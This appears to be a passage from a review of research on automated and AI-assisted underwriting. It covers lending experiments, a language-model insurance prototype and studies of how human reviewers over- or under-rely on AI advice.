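Jansen and colleagues tested this using the lender's own rules. For high-risk borrowers, a loan above 125% of the car's value needed an exception and a higher interest rate. An underwriter who wanted to win the business would prefer a loan just under that line, where she could still offer a competitive rate. Human-underwritten loans did bunch there, and these borrowers had weaker credit scores, more debt relative to income and more past bankruptcies than those the software accepted at the same level. Within one percentage point of the line, the underwriters' usual discount on the interest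 rate was also about 0.27 points larger below it than above.

These loans eventually performed badly. After 12 months, the software had almost no extra advantage in defaults just below the line, so a lender that evaluated its underwriters then would have missed the problem. The extra advantage grew to 4.3 points after 24 months and 8 points after 36 months. The software's advantage in profit just below the line was 7.5 points, compared with 2.7 overall.

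Insurers have similar thresholds. One hard stop in Singh and Bhowmick's prototype is $10 million of insured value at a single location, and an underwriter paid for volume may be tempted to value a building at $9.9 million to stay below it. If that building is underinsured, the insurer might not find out until a fire several years later. Replacing the underwriter with software would remove the temptation, but a better bonus scheme might too. Jansen and colleagues measured their 10.2% gain against underwriters with particular incentives, so an insurer that pays its staff differently should expect a different number.

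Jansen and colleagues also tested the effect of complexity, which they define as the expected error in predicting whether a loan will default. The software's lead over people was widest on complex loans, where human judgment might be expected to help most. Its lead was also wide for weak borrowers. In the quarter of loans with the lowest credit scores, the software earned 4.1 points more than people did, compared with 1.9 points more in the highest quarter.

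Jansen and colleagues conclude in the published version of *Rise of the Machines* that people and software performed similarly on low-risk, simple loans. The 1.9-point difference in the 2021 figures suggests that the underwriters did slightly worse. Still, a lender would gain much more by automating difficult loans than these, whereas many insurers plan to automate mainly the simple cases.

Indarte doubts that complexity and incentives are separate explanations. A complex file may be easier to manipulate because a manager is less able to see that the underwriter has been too generous. She proposes checking whether underwriters exploited the 125% line more often on complex loans. If they did, better pay might fix much of what looks like limited ability.

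She also asks whether software would do as well with small business loans, where soft information matters more. The same doubt applies to commercial insurance.

More importantly for insurers that keep a human in the loop, nobody in this experiment reviewed a recommendation. It compared full automation with people who decided without the software's help. More than a fifth of the software's own loans defaulted, so there were many bad loans for a reviewer with extra information to catch. She might also have approved the loans that earned her $41 without checking them carefully. We can't tell from the experiment which would have happened more often.

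### What loan officers overlook and what they find out

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) studies the small-business loans that Indarte asks about. Liu obtained records of more than 30,000 loans that a Chinese lender made between 2011 and 2015. The lender assigned borrowers to loan officers at random and charged all borrowers about the same interest rate, so the officers mainly decided whom to lend to and how much. They had no software to score the borrowers, unlike officers at another Chinese lender, who worked with recommendations.

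Liu trained a model on some of the loans to predict repayment and then applied it to the rest. Each month, the model reassigned the loan sizes that officers had already approved among the same borrowers, giving the largest loans to the safest borrowers without increasing the total lent. No borrower could get more than he had asked for. Liu estimates that this would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%.

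The 38% is far more than the 10.2% in car lending, but it's weaker evidence because the lender never made the reshuffled loans. A borrower who repaid $5,000 might not have repaid $10,000, so Liu had to estimate how loan size affects repayment and fill in the missing outcomes. If that estimate is wrong, the 38% is wrong too. However, the method doesn't require guesses about people who never got a loan, because it only moves money among borrowers the officers had already approved.

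The officers seem to have lost most of this money by ignoring data. Liu identifies 147 variables that help predict repayment (counting each category of a field separately), but the officers used only 25 to 56 of them. They also mostly considered each fact on its own, whereas the model could learn, for example, that education matters more in some industries than in others.

The officers also overreacted to alarming numbers. They gave smaller loans than the risk justified to borrowers who had at least one accounting figure in the worst 5%, such as a collapse in cash flow. Liu found that 28.1% of borrowers who later defaulted had such a figure, compared with 15.8% of those who repaid. Such a figure is a moderate warning sign; if 20% of all borrowers default, about 31% of those with one would default.

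But the officers also investigated further when they saw an alarming figure. They could study photographs of the business, or telephone the borrower, his family or his coworkers, which they did in about half of cases. To gauge what they learned, Liu modeled each officer's usual response to the recorded data and measured how far her actual decision departed from it. Those departures strongly predicted how the loans turned out. They must also include some of the random variation that Kahneman calls noise, so the fact that they predicted outcomes at all is a good sign that the officers had learned something real.

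Probably the best argument for keeping people involved is that the officers knew when to call for more information, even though they were bad at weighing 147 numbers, which software does easily. An insurance underwriter who sees a huge claim in an otherwise clean record might ask the broker whether the cause has been fixed. Liu didn't test the obvious combination, in which the model weighs the recorded data and the officer adjusts only for what she learned on the call. The officers' habit of overreacting suggests that some would adjust too much.

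### When the past stops being a guide

The US Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that insures mortgages, changed its rules in 2016 to let software replace mandatory manual underwriting for some high-risk borrowers. Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024) studied this kind of automation and, according to Khoei's *When Models Fail* (2025), found that high-risk borrowers got more credit with no increase in default. If so, manual underwriting had been turning away people who would have repaid about as well as those it accepted. The gain would then be extra loans rather than a lower default rate, and an insurer that looked only at its loss ratio would miss a similar gain.

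Khoei examines what happened when the pandemic struck. Models learn from past borrowers, who were a poor guide to borrowers in 2020 because people lost their jobs suddenly and programmes that let borrowers postpone payments made some credit scores look better than they should have.

Khoei studied lenders that automated a larger share of car loan decisions above certain credit scores, because she had no lottery like the one Jansen and colleagues used. Borrowers just above such a threshold are much like those just below it, except that software is more likely to decide their applications. A difference in their default rates therefore probably comes from the method of underwriting. Khoei compared these groups before and after the pandemic began.

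Before the pandemic, she found no significant difference in defaults between automated and manual loans. This fits the small gap that Jansen and colleagues found among safer borrowers, since the thresholds were at fairly high credit scores. Afterwards, the automated loans defaulted more than the manual ones. Underwriters had started to approve smaller and shorter loans that covered less of the car's value, whereas the software's approvals changed little.

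Khoei credits the underwriters' judgment, arguing that they discounted inflated credit scores and anticipated layoffs in the industries that the pandemic hit hardest. That is plausible, but a memo from head office urging caution would have had much the same effect on the loans. The lenders could also have lowered the software's cap on loan size without waiting to retrain it, so the people who left its settings unchanged are partly to blame for its failure.

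Lenders also raised interest rates on automated loans, apparently because they recognised the added risk. Khoei acknowledges that the higher payments may explain part of the increase in defaults. The default rates may therefore make the model's predictions look somewhat worse than they were.

She also compared lenders that automated everything with lenders that used both methods. The fully automated ones did worse after the pandemic began, mainly with borrowers who had low incomes, low credit scores or loans that were large relative to the car's value. Jansen and colleagues had found that software's advantage was greatest among weak borrowers. Both results can be right, because a model can judge risky borrowers very well until the reasons they default change. But the comparison between lenders is less convincing than the one at the thresholds, since fully automated lenders may differ from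 the others in ways besides automation.

An insurer could face a similar problem if rebuilding costs suddenly jumped or courts began to award much larger damages. It might then want its underwriters to take over more of the work. The lenders in Khoei's study that still had underwriters sent them only a modestly larger share of loans, because the existing staff were busy and hiring took time. An insurer that had cut its underwriting team while the model was doing well would be even less able to respond.

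### Language models on insurance cases

None of these lending systems had to read an inspection report. For that, the most relevant test is the one by Roy and Singh, whose prototype drafted the recommendation on the apartment building. Their 500 cases came from a collection made by the company Snorkel AI, and the model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. The overall agreement with the experts, 92% or 96% with the critic, hides a large difference between easy and hard cases:

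| Type of case | Number | Agreement without critic | Agreement with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 100 | 98% | 99% |
| Medium | 250 | 93% | 97% |
| Complex | 150 | 85% | 93% |

The critic made little difference on simple renewals but prevented about half the errors on complex cases. In one case, a restaurant's application said it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The first draft recommended standard terms, and the critic detected the bar on the menu. Across all 500 cases, the system would have wrongly accepted 18 risks without the critic and 5 with it. That reduction is probably worth more to an insurer than the four-point gain in agreement, because one bad policy can cost far more than losing a good one.

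The experts score 100% by definition because their final answers set the standard. Several experienced underwriters reviewed each case and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements, so an individual underwriter who disagreed with the final answer would have been wrong by this standard. Roy and Singh also mention a human benchmark of 98% on the complex cases, which is hard to reconcile with 100% overall unless it refers to individual underwriters. If it does, the software with its critic scored five percentage points lower than individual underwriters on those cases.

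Agreement is also easier to reach on these decisions than on price. The system had to recommend whether to bind, decline or refer each case. Two underwriters who quoted $9,500 and $16,700 for the same risk would both count as having chosen to bind, so underwriters could agree perfectly on this test and still show the 55% spread in prices from the noise audit. Agreement also doesn't measure profit. In car lending, software did better because it made different decisions from underwriters, and those differences would have counted as mistakes in a test like this one.

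Roy and Singh call their results an upper bound on what an insurer should expect, because real submissions are messier than curated cases. Their stress tests support this. In 30 cases with deliberately inconsistent documents, the system detected the inconsistency in 13 without the critic and 27 with it. In 20 cases from unfamiliar lines of business, it referred 4 to a person without the critic and all 20 with it. These samples are small, but a system that rarely signals uncertainty about unfamiliar business is dangerous for an underwriter who reads closely only when the software signals uncertainty.

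Roy and Singh report that the same model scored only 55.3% on a general benchmark of financial tasks, though the tasks are too different to compare directly. Newer models may well do better on both, but a higher score would still only measure agreement with an answer key.

The software took up most of the half-hour that each case needed with this system, running for 20 minutes with the critic or 15 without it. The underwriter spent 5 to 10 minutes on review, compared with 120 minutes to do the whole case by hand. That is enough time to read the draft and open a document or two, but not to go through the submission again.

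An insurer mainly needs to know whether those few minutes are enough, and the test didn't measure that. The 96% is the agreement rate for the drafts before an underwriter changed anything. With the critic, 20 of the 500 drafts were wrong. If a reviewer corrected half of them and left the correct drafts alone, agreement would rise to 98%. If she also overturned 5% of the 480 correct drafts, it would fall to about 93%. Roy and Singh say they tracked underwriters' override rate, but they give no figure for it. To find out how good reviewers are, researchers would have to show them drafts with known errors and count how many they catch.

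## Controlled experiments on people who review AI output

Researchers have used cases with known answers to test how lenders, recruiters, radiologists, tutors and many crowd workers review AI output. Some of these people accepted most of the AI's mistakes, while others ignored advice that was better than their own judgment. Professional lenders, whose work is the closest to insurance underwriting, mostly ignored good advice.

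### Loan specialists and a simplified score

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, recruited 149 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors in the United States, with an average of 12 years in lending. In autumn 2024, each of them approved or refused 60 applications from real customers of the lender Home Credit, the first ten for practice. Each application showed the loan amount, the regular payment, the applicant's age, income and months in the current job, and three credit scores. Participants earned $0.10 for each correct decision, which meant approving someone who later paid on time or refusing someone who didn't.

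The AI was a statistical model that Dreyfuss and Hoong had trained on about 300,000 Home Credit applicants. Given one borrower who paid on time and one who didn't, it ranked the on-time payer higher in about 79% of cases. Each participant worked through ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they had no AI, and in another they saw the model's estimate of the chance that the applicant would repay. In the other three they saw only whether that estimate was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

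| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 67.8% |
| The probability | 69.8% |
| Yes or no at 30% | 68.8% |
| Yes or no at 50% | 73.8% |
| Yes or no at 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% signal raised accuracy by 6 percentage points compared with no AI and by 4 compared with showing the probability. Participants took 42.6 seconds per application with the signal, about 7% less than with the probability. That saves only about 50 minutes over 1,000 applications, so the gain in accuracy is the more interesting result.

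Before running the experiment, Dreyfuss and Hoong registered their prediction that the 50% signal would perform best, so they didn't just pick the best of five results afterwards. Their estimate is fairly imprecise, though. When they compared decisions on the same applications, the signal's advantage over the probability shrank to 2.9 points, with a standard error of 1.4, so the true gain could be close to zero or above 5 points.

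Approving every applicant would have been right 66% of the time, and the specialists without AI did barely better. This may be partly because they saw only eight facts about each applicant, far fewer than a real loan file contains. Copying the model would have been right 82% of the time, so even with the best signal, the specialists' overrides lowered accuracy by 8 points.

### How less information can improve a decision

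The model had used every fact on the application, and the specialists were told this in their instructions. Once the model's score was known, a specialist's own estimate did not help to predict repayment. The best policy was to approve whenever the score was above 50%, but the specialists gave their own estimates too much weight.

Suppose half of all applicants repay. A loan officer reads an application and estimates a 35% chance of repayment, while the model estimates 55%. She should approve the loan, but if she double-counts the facts that both estimates rely on, she multiplies odds of about 0.54 by odds of 1.22, gets a 40% chance of repayment and refuses.

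Now she sees only "yes, above 50%". The score could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, so she might reasonably take it to be about 75%. She multiplies the odds again, gets a 62% chance, and approves the loan. She makes the same mistake in combining the evidence, but it no longer changes her decision. She would also approve an applicant with a score of 95%, as she would have if she had seen the exact number.

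Simplifying the score to a yes or no can also do harm. If the officer's own estimate is only 20%, a "yes" raises it to 43%, so she refuses every applicant with that signal, including one who scored 95%. She would have approved him if she had seen his score. The yes/no signal therefore helps only if it leads her to approve more borderline applicants than it leads her to refuse strong ones. In the experiment, specialists generally followed the 50% signal when their own estimate was between 40% and 90%, and enough applications fell in that range for the signal to help overall.

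Where the line is set matters a good deal. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best line is usually close to the point where a lender relying on the model alone would be indifferent between approving and refusing. Here that point was a 50% chance of repayment, because both kinds of mistake cost the same. With the line at 70%, an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying gets a "no", although approving him is the better choice.

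An insurer would need a different cutoff. If a bad risk costs it $5,000 and a good policy earns $500, as in the earlier worked example, it should accept an application only when the chance of a good risk is above 91%. A similar imbalance between losses and earnings might also explain why many participants told Dreyfuss and Hoong that they preferred a cutoff above 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that lenders learn to pick out clearly good applicants. That habit may have suited jobs where a default costs much more than a good loan earns.

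A yes/no signal is also much less useful to an underwriter who has to set a premium, because the premium depends on how good the risk is. Two buildings that both qualify for cover may deserve very different premiums. The result therefore applies best to small standard policies that the insurer either accepts or declines at a set price.

### Who gained, and what has followed

Men and women were about equally accurate without AI, but the 50% signal raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6. Less experienced specialists started 8 points behind more experienced ones and made up about half the gap with AI. Specialists who thought they had little knowledge that the model lacked gained 7.4 points, compared with 4.2 for the rest. Willingness to take the model's advice probably explains much of this. But the sample included only about 60 men, and Dreyfuss and Hoong made many such comparisons,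 so an insurer shouldn't expect the same gap between men and women among its own staff.

Letting underwriters choose their own display may not work well. At the end of the experiment, 69 participants chose to continue with the probability, 45 chose a yes/no signal and 35 wanted no AI. Of those who had done best with a yes/no signal, only 31% chose one, and half chose the probability.

Dreyfuss and Hoong also estimated each specialist's habits from her past decisions and predicted which signal would suit her. About 55% of specialists would keep the 50% line, 30% would move to the 70% line and 15% to the 30% line. They predict that this would add 2.5 points of accuracy, but no specialist made decisions with these individually chosen signals.

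Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a test of personalised signals with 200 to 300 loan staff. According to the change log of the AEA RCT Registry (2025), they first planned to compare personalised signals only with the general 50% line, but in May 2025 they added a group that gets whichever signal performed best in the trial's first stage. The addition is sensible, since personalisation might otherwise look good only because the general line was badly placed. The entry of 31 May 2025 lists the trial as ongoing and contains no results. Each comparison group was to have only 50 to 75 people, so a gain of 2.5 points could be hard to tell from chance.

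However, Dreyfuss and Hoong note that simplified scores were no better than full ones in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky. Its participants were crowd workers, and they saw the average score for a band instead of a plain yes or no. Either difference could have affected the result. Until someone repeats the lending result, an insurer should test a simplified score on its own underwriters before adopting it.

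### If the model is wrong or the underwriter knows more

The yes/no signal works by getting people to switch to the model's answer, so its value depends on how often the model is right when they switch. If the signal changes 10% of decisions and the model is right in 70% of those cases, accuracy rises by 4 points, about the gain Dreyfuss and Hoong found. If the model is right in only 40% of them, accuracy falls by 2 points. A model that is right 82% of the time overall can still do badly on the cases that experienced underwriters dispute, because those cases are often unusual.

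If the model never received the inspection report for the apartment building with original wiring, an underwriter who has read the report should trust her own judgment more than the loan specialists should have trusted theirs. A signal that made her more likely to accept the building would then make her decision worse.

A yes-or-no recommendation can also lead a loan officer with soft information to the wrong decision, because it doesn't show how close the case is. Suppose the model gives a small business a 45% chance of repaying, and the owner's explanation of last spring's cash-flow problem doubles the odds. The right estimate is now 62%, so the officer should approve the loan. If she sees only "no, below 50%" and assumes the score is about 25%, the same explanation raises her estimate to just 40%, and she refuses.

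Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory allows for this. Someone who combines information correctly should always see the full score, and the theory's rule for placing the line works only if the people who follow the signal have cases much like everyone else's. Underwriters who have just spoken to a broker may well have different cases. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running further experiments in which people have information that the model lacks, such as an interview.

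It could help if the software showed "check this one" for scores in the middle, in addition to "yes" and "no". The officer in the example would then know that the owner's explanation might decide the matter. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) presents a theoretical model of advice when review is costly. In the model, the best advice can group cases from both sides of the approval line, because the main purpose of the advice is to get people to open the right cases. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's mortgage tools already sort applications into categories that include "refer", but Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment did not test a three-way signal.

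More soft information doesn't always improve decisions. Wan and Chandrasekhar (2019), in *Joint Lending, Not Borrowing*, found that credit officers were 28% less likely to assess applications correctly when they also received soft information such as the applicant's caste. Officers who worked in pairs did better, especially if the two came from different castes. An underwriter who says she knows something the model doesn't may be relying on useful information, such as an electrician's contract, or on her dislike of a neighbourhood.

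Commercial lending would be a better guide to commercial insurance than these consumer loans. Su (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, has registered a trial that randomly assigns an AI assistant to some of a bank's loan officers. The trial compares these officers with unaided officers and with the AI alone, and measures when they follow its advice.

### When people accept the AI's mistakes

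Beck and colleagues set a task that looks easier than the loan specialists' task of forming a view of each applicant. Their 2,784 participants checked emissions figures taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and participants had to judge whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted errors in four of the seven figures that counted toward the results.

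Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the figures that did not meet the task's definitions, although those definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on correct ones.

An underwriter who compares the form with the extracted data would probably notice that the software recorded 1 unit where the form has 15. She is more likely to miss a rule that nobody has applied, such as the one on the daycare in Roy and Singh's test, because she can't catch that by checking numbers against documents alone.

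Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it. They caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. More than half of the figures in the experiment were wrong, so the result doesn't show that insurers should hire sceptics. Suppose a sceptic catches 10 percentage points more of the errors than a colleague but also rejects 5 points more of the correct figures. Her overall accuracy would be 3.6 points higher than the colleague's in this experiment, but 4.6 points lower with an engine that is wrong in 2.4% of files.

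Requiring people to type in the right figure did not appear to reduce their overall accuracy, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to object, but no worse at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment with 290 people, measures willingness to object separately from this ability for that reason. An insurer that tracked only accuracy would miss the drop in willingness to object, which matters if a missed error costs far more than a false alarm.

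Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so some of the missed errors may have been hard to spot even without AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) included such a group in a test with tutors and crowd workers. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more mistakes than people who didn't. When the suggestion came without an explanation, tutors were wrong in 66% of these cases and crowd workers in 75.5%, so expertise helped only a little.

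People also adopt an AI's biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen CVs with simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one, but chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time when the AI was biased. The candidates were similarly qualified, so the recommendation could easily decide the choice. Underwriters also face many close decisions, and a small bias in the AI's recommendations could decide most of them the same way.

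### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 CVs for a software engineering job and judge only the candidates' mathematical ability. He knew how good each candidate was at mathematics because he based the CVs on people who had taken an international skills test. Some recruiters had no AI, and the rest had a perfect, good or weaker AI and knew which kind it was.

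Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the weaker one. They spent less time on each CV and were more likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. Recruiters with the weaker AI improved as they went along, apparently because they learned when to trust it.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a version of the checking calculation. Suppose half of the candidates are good, a careful check always gives the right answer, and checking costs the recruiter a fifth of what a correct decision is worth to her. If the AI alone is right 65% of the time, she checks about 90% of the CVs and her overall accuracy is 98.6%. If the AI improves to 75%, she checks only 60% and her overall accuracy falls to 96%.

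Inattention can't be the full explanation, because a recruiter who paid no attention and copied every answer from the perfect AI would have scored 100%. Experienced recruiters accounted for the results, and they did worse with the better AI than inexperienced ones did. Dell'Acqua found that their habit of thinking for themselves helped them with the weaker AI but hurt them with the perfect one, which means some of them were rejecting correct advice.

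The study dates from about 2022. In the more recent fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people's reduced effort lowered their accuracy only slightly. Dell'Acqua suggests that firms may sometimes do better with a lower-quality AI. For an insurer, this would be an expensive way to keep underwriters attentive, because a worse engine would also make more mistakes in ranking the files that nobody opens.

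### Why people make opposite mistakes

In a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's advice, much as the loan specialists did. The researchers concluded that, unless these habits could be corrected, a hospital should usually send a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to both.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), ordinary people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. They were right 61.8% of the time alone and 66.2% of the time after seeing AI recommendations that were 76.3% accurate. Even with the recommendations, 91% were less accurate than the AI, and participants didn't change how they used it as the experiment went on.

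People could easily form their own opinions in all of these tasks. Anyone can guess an age from a face, and a lender with 12 years' experience will have a view of an applicant within seconds. Once people have an opinion, they tend to stick to it. Checking an emissions figure against a set of definitions takes work before a person can form any opinion, so it is easier to accept the suggestion.

People who know that a task is too hard for them can benefit greatly from AI advice, but they have little chance of noticing when it is wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) included visual puzzles that people solved 24.6% of the time without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time with AI support. They agreed with the AI most of the time and recovered from relatively few of its errors.

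Studies report different rates of over-reliance partly because they define it differently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and then switches to the AI's wrong one. *AI Knows Best?* counts every wrong answer to a question the AI also got wrong, including mistakes the person would have made anyway. The second definition will produce a much higher figure for the same behaviour.

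None of these experiments isolated the effect of how easily people can form their own opinion, so this explanation is only a reasonable guess. If it is right, the same underwriter could rely on the AI too much and too little on one submission. She might accept the extracted data without checking it, because checking means opening a 60-page document, and then override a sound risk score because she has firm views about restaurants. Training her to trust the AI less would help her catch errors in the data but also make her more likely to override sound scores.

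### What happened when researchers tried remedies

One popular idea is to make people decide before they see the recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To trust or to think* that this and similar ways of forcing people to think reduced over-reliance. However, committing to an answer first might make people who already ignore good advice ignore it more often.

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested whether the order of information affected their loan specialists' decisions. The specialists usually saw the application first, but in a random 10% of cases they saw the AI's signal first. The experiment also varied whether participants had to state an estimate before seeing the second piece of information. Neither change had a systematic effect on decisions. Only about 600 decisions had the AI's signal first, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but order wasn't the main reason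 the specialists ignored the model.

Another approach is to collect the two judgments separately and combine them by a fixed rule, so that the person never has to decide how much to trust the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this makes human and AI decisions more accurate. But an insurer would lose most of the time savings, because underwriters would have to work through each case by hand instead of reviewing a draft. The approach could be practical for a sample of files or for the largest accounts, but hardly for all of them.

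Explanations have mixed effects. In the puzzle experiment, people were not measurably more accurate with explanations than with the AI's prediction alone. People who saw a language model's explanation agreed with the AI 84.2% of the time and recovered from 16.2% of its errors, compared with 75.8% and 37.5% when they saw probabilities. Those differences may be partly chance, but they suggest that a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *AI Knows Best?*, the tutors' advantage over crowd workers remained when the AI highlighted the relevant passages but was no longer significant when it gave written reasons.

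Explanations may work better if people have to do something with them. According to *First Impressions* (2026), Li and colleagues found that combining explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. An underwriter, for example, might have to answer a question about the wiring before she can accept the discount. Researchers have also shown explanations to working loan evaluators, and those results are a better guide to underwriting than results from puzzles.

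Paying reviewers for accuracy has helped little so far. Beck and colleagues tested this only weakly, with a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10%. Dreyfuss and Hoong paid for every correct decision, and their specialists still lost much of the model's advantage. Higher pay can't help reviewers who believe their wrong answers are right.

Neither study paid people specifically for finding the AI's errors. An insurer that tried this would have to be careful about false alarms. In the earlier example with 830 unflagged files, a reviewer could collect the bonus for all 20 bad risks by objecting to every file.

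## Field experiments with lenders

Most participants in the laboratory experiments had only a small payment at stake. Several lenders have let researchers change the tools of staff who were deciding on real loans, where mistakes cost the lender money. People kept a say in the decision in these experiments, unlike at the car lender studied by Jansen and colleagues, which replaced its underwriters with software on half of its applications. The results are more favourable to human judgment than most of the laboratory evidence, though the gains came from a fairly narrow set of cases.

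### A score for the loan committee

In October 2010 the Colombian bank BancaMia made about 20,000 loans, averaging less than $1,300 each, to very small businesses. These businesses had no audited accounts, so loan officers gathered the figures themselves. To estimate a restaurant's sales, for example, an officer might count the tables served at lunchtime and multiply by the average price of a meal.

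A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then decided on the loan. If they couldn't agree, they could send the officer back for more information or refer the application to a regional manager, whose base wage was at least four times a loan officer's.

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) tested whether a credit score would help loan committees. During a four-month trial in eight branches, a research assistant sat in on meetings and randomly assigned each application to one of three groups. The committee saw no score for the first group and saw the score from the start for the second. For the third, it had to reach a provisional decision first, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards and could then change its mind.

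Without a score, committees failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications, which then needed a manager or a second meeting. Providing a score reduced that share by 4.6 percentage points, or about 42%. Referrals to the regional manager roughly halved, and requests for more information fell by about a quarter.

Committees spent an average of 4.7 minutes on an application without a score and somewhat longer on one with a score. The extra effort went mainly into difficult applications, such as those for larger amounts. An insurer that judged a similar tool only by its underwriters' minutes per file would consider it a failure, even if it saved senior underwriters a lot of time.

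When committees had to make a provisional decision before seeing the score, three quarters of the increase in decisions came at that stage, and they almost never changed their minds afterwards. The score was calculated from information they already had, so it gave them little new information. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the prospect of a score gave committee members a stronger incentive to use what they knew, but they couldn't establish exactly why. Members may have felt safer making a decision they could justify with a number if the loan went bad, or they may have been less willing to exaggerate a friend's creditworthiness.

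Dell'Acqua's recruiters, by contrast, put in less effort when they had better AI. One possible reason for the difference is that BancaMia's score estimated default risk but did not recommend a loan amount. Committees refused only 0.3% of the applications they decided without a score, and they changed the requested amount on 92% of those they approved. They therefore still had to decide how much to lend after seeing the score, whereas a recruiter could copy the AI's answer.

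It is less clear whether the score improved the decisions. Among the randomly assigned applications, default rates did not differ significantly between loans approved with and without a score. Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight pilot branches with similar branches that had no scores, and found fewer defaults and higher profits in the pilot branches. The researchers chose the branches and the starting date themselves, so the bank couldn't have picked branches it expected to improve. But eight branches is a small sample, and a change in one town's economy could affect many of a branch's loans at once.

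By the fourth month, committees were also deciding more unscored applications, perhaps because they had learned to predict roughly what the score would be. If so, the trial's estimate of the benefit is too low.

### A slider for trade credit

Unlike BancaMia's committees, the 428 lenders in *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) already received recommended amounts that they could override. The experiment made it easier for half of them to depart from the advice. The lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay for goods later. They used a platform called Credit2B, whose statistical model predicted whether each customer would pay late and recommended a credit line, the most the supplier should let the customer owe.

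At the end of November 2018, a random half of the lenders got a slider set to the recommended amount. They could move it towards "conservative" or "aggressive" if they had private information about the customer. Many had needed a Credit2B report to get a loan approved within their own company, and moving the slider changed the figure in that report. The lenders did not know they were in an experiment.

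Credit2B did not save the slider movements, so Costello and colleagues measured the gap between the recommended amount and the amount each customer actually owed. Before the experiment, this gap averaged about 51% of the recommendation. It then grew by 18 percentage points more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. Costello and colleagues call this an 18% larger increase, but they calculated it in percentage points of the recommended credit line. On a $100,000 recommendation, an 18-point increase would raise the average gap from about $51,000 to $69,000.

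Lenders without the slider therefore did not follow the model closely. The experiment compares lenders who had more freedom with lenders who had less, so it can't show how well the model would have done if everyone had followed it exactly.

The slider didn't increase lending overall. Lenders made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and they moved credit towards customers with lower scores. They had commented in the past year on 18% of the customers for whom they departed furthest from the model, compared with 6% of the rest. One comment in the platform's files reads "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer", which could easily justify an override if the rumour is true.

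The overrides seem to have helped over the next two months. Costello and colleagues estimate that late payments fell 13% more for lenders with the slider. Their customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit bureau, rose 2.8 points more on a 100-point scale.

These improvements were concentrated among private companies without a Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. There was little or no sign of an advantage for publicly traded companies or for private companies with such accounts. Costello and colleagues take this as evidence that models can now use unconventional public information as well as financial statements. That is plausible, but a company with no social media accounts is probably also smaller and has less data of every kind.

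For a commercial insurer, the result suggests that an underwriter's conversation with a broker is more useful for a small private contractor than for a listed company. But the evidence is weaker than the size of the trial implies. Costello and colleagues did not register their subgroups in advance. Their later machine-learning search for groups also picked out private companies with little social media presence, but it identified where lenders changed their behaviour most, whether or not the changes helped. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board.

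### When the lender wants more than repayment

Discretion seems to have made credit risk worse for customers with many suppliers, for whom lenders faced the most competition. Late payments rose relative to the group without the slider, and slightly more debts went to collection agencies. But the rise in late payments was only marginally significant, and the fall in these customers' Experian scores could easily have been chance.

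Lenders may have accepted this risk to win sales. Costello and colleagues report that orders rose by 68% more for lenders with the slider than for the other group. That figure is on a logarithmic scale and equals about 97% as an ordinary percentage. The estimate is very imprecise, and the true effect could be anywhere from about 4% to 270%.

The order data cover each lender's whole business, so they don't show that the extra orders came from the customers suppliers were competing for. Total credit didn't rise detectably either, which is odd if sales on credit nearly doubled. It is plausible that lenders traded risk for sales, but the evidence for it from this experiment is weak.

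If lenders did make that trade, the decision was their own, because Credit2B's developers had trained its model only to predict late payment. Suppose a customer wants to buy another $50,000 of goods that cost the supplier $40,000. The supplier earns $10,000 if the customer pays and loses $40,000 if the customer never does, so the sale is worthwhile as long as the chance of non-payment is below 20%. If the chance is 8%, the supplier earns $6,000 on average. A cautious credit line that blocked the sale would reduce the supplier's risk of not being paid, but also its expected profit.

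Insurers face the same problem when an underwriter agrees with the technical price but discounts it because the broker also brings ten good accounts. If the insurer judged her override only by claims, it would learn little about whether the override was worthwhile.

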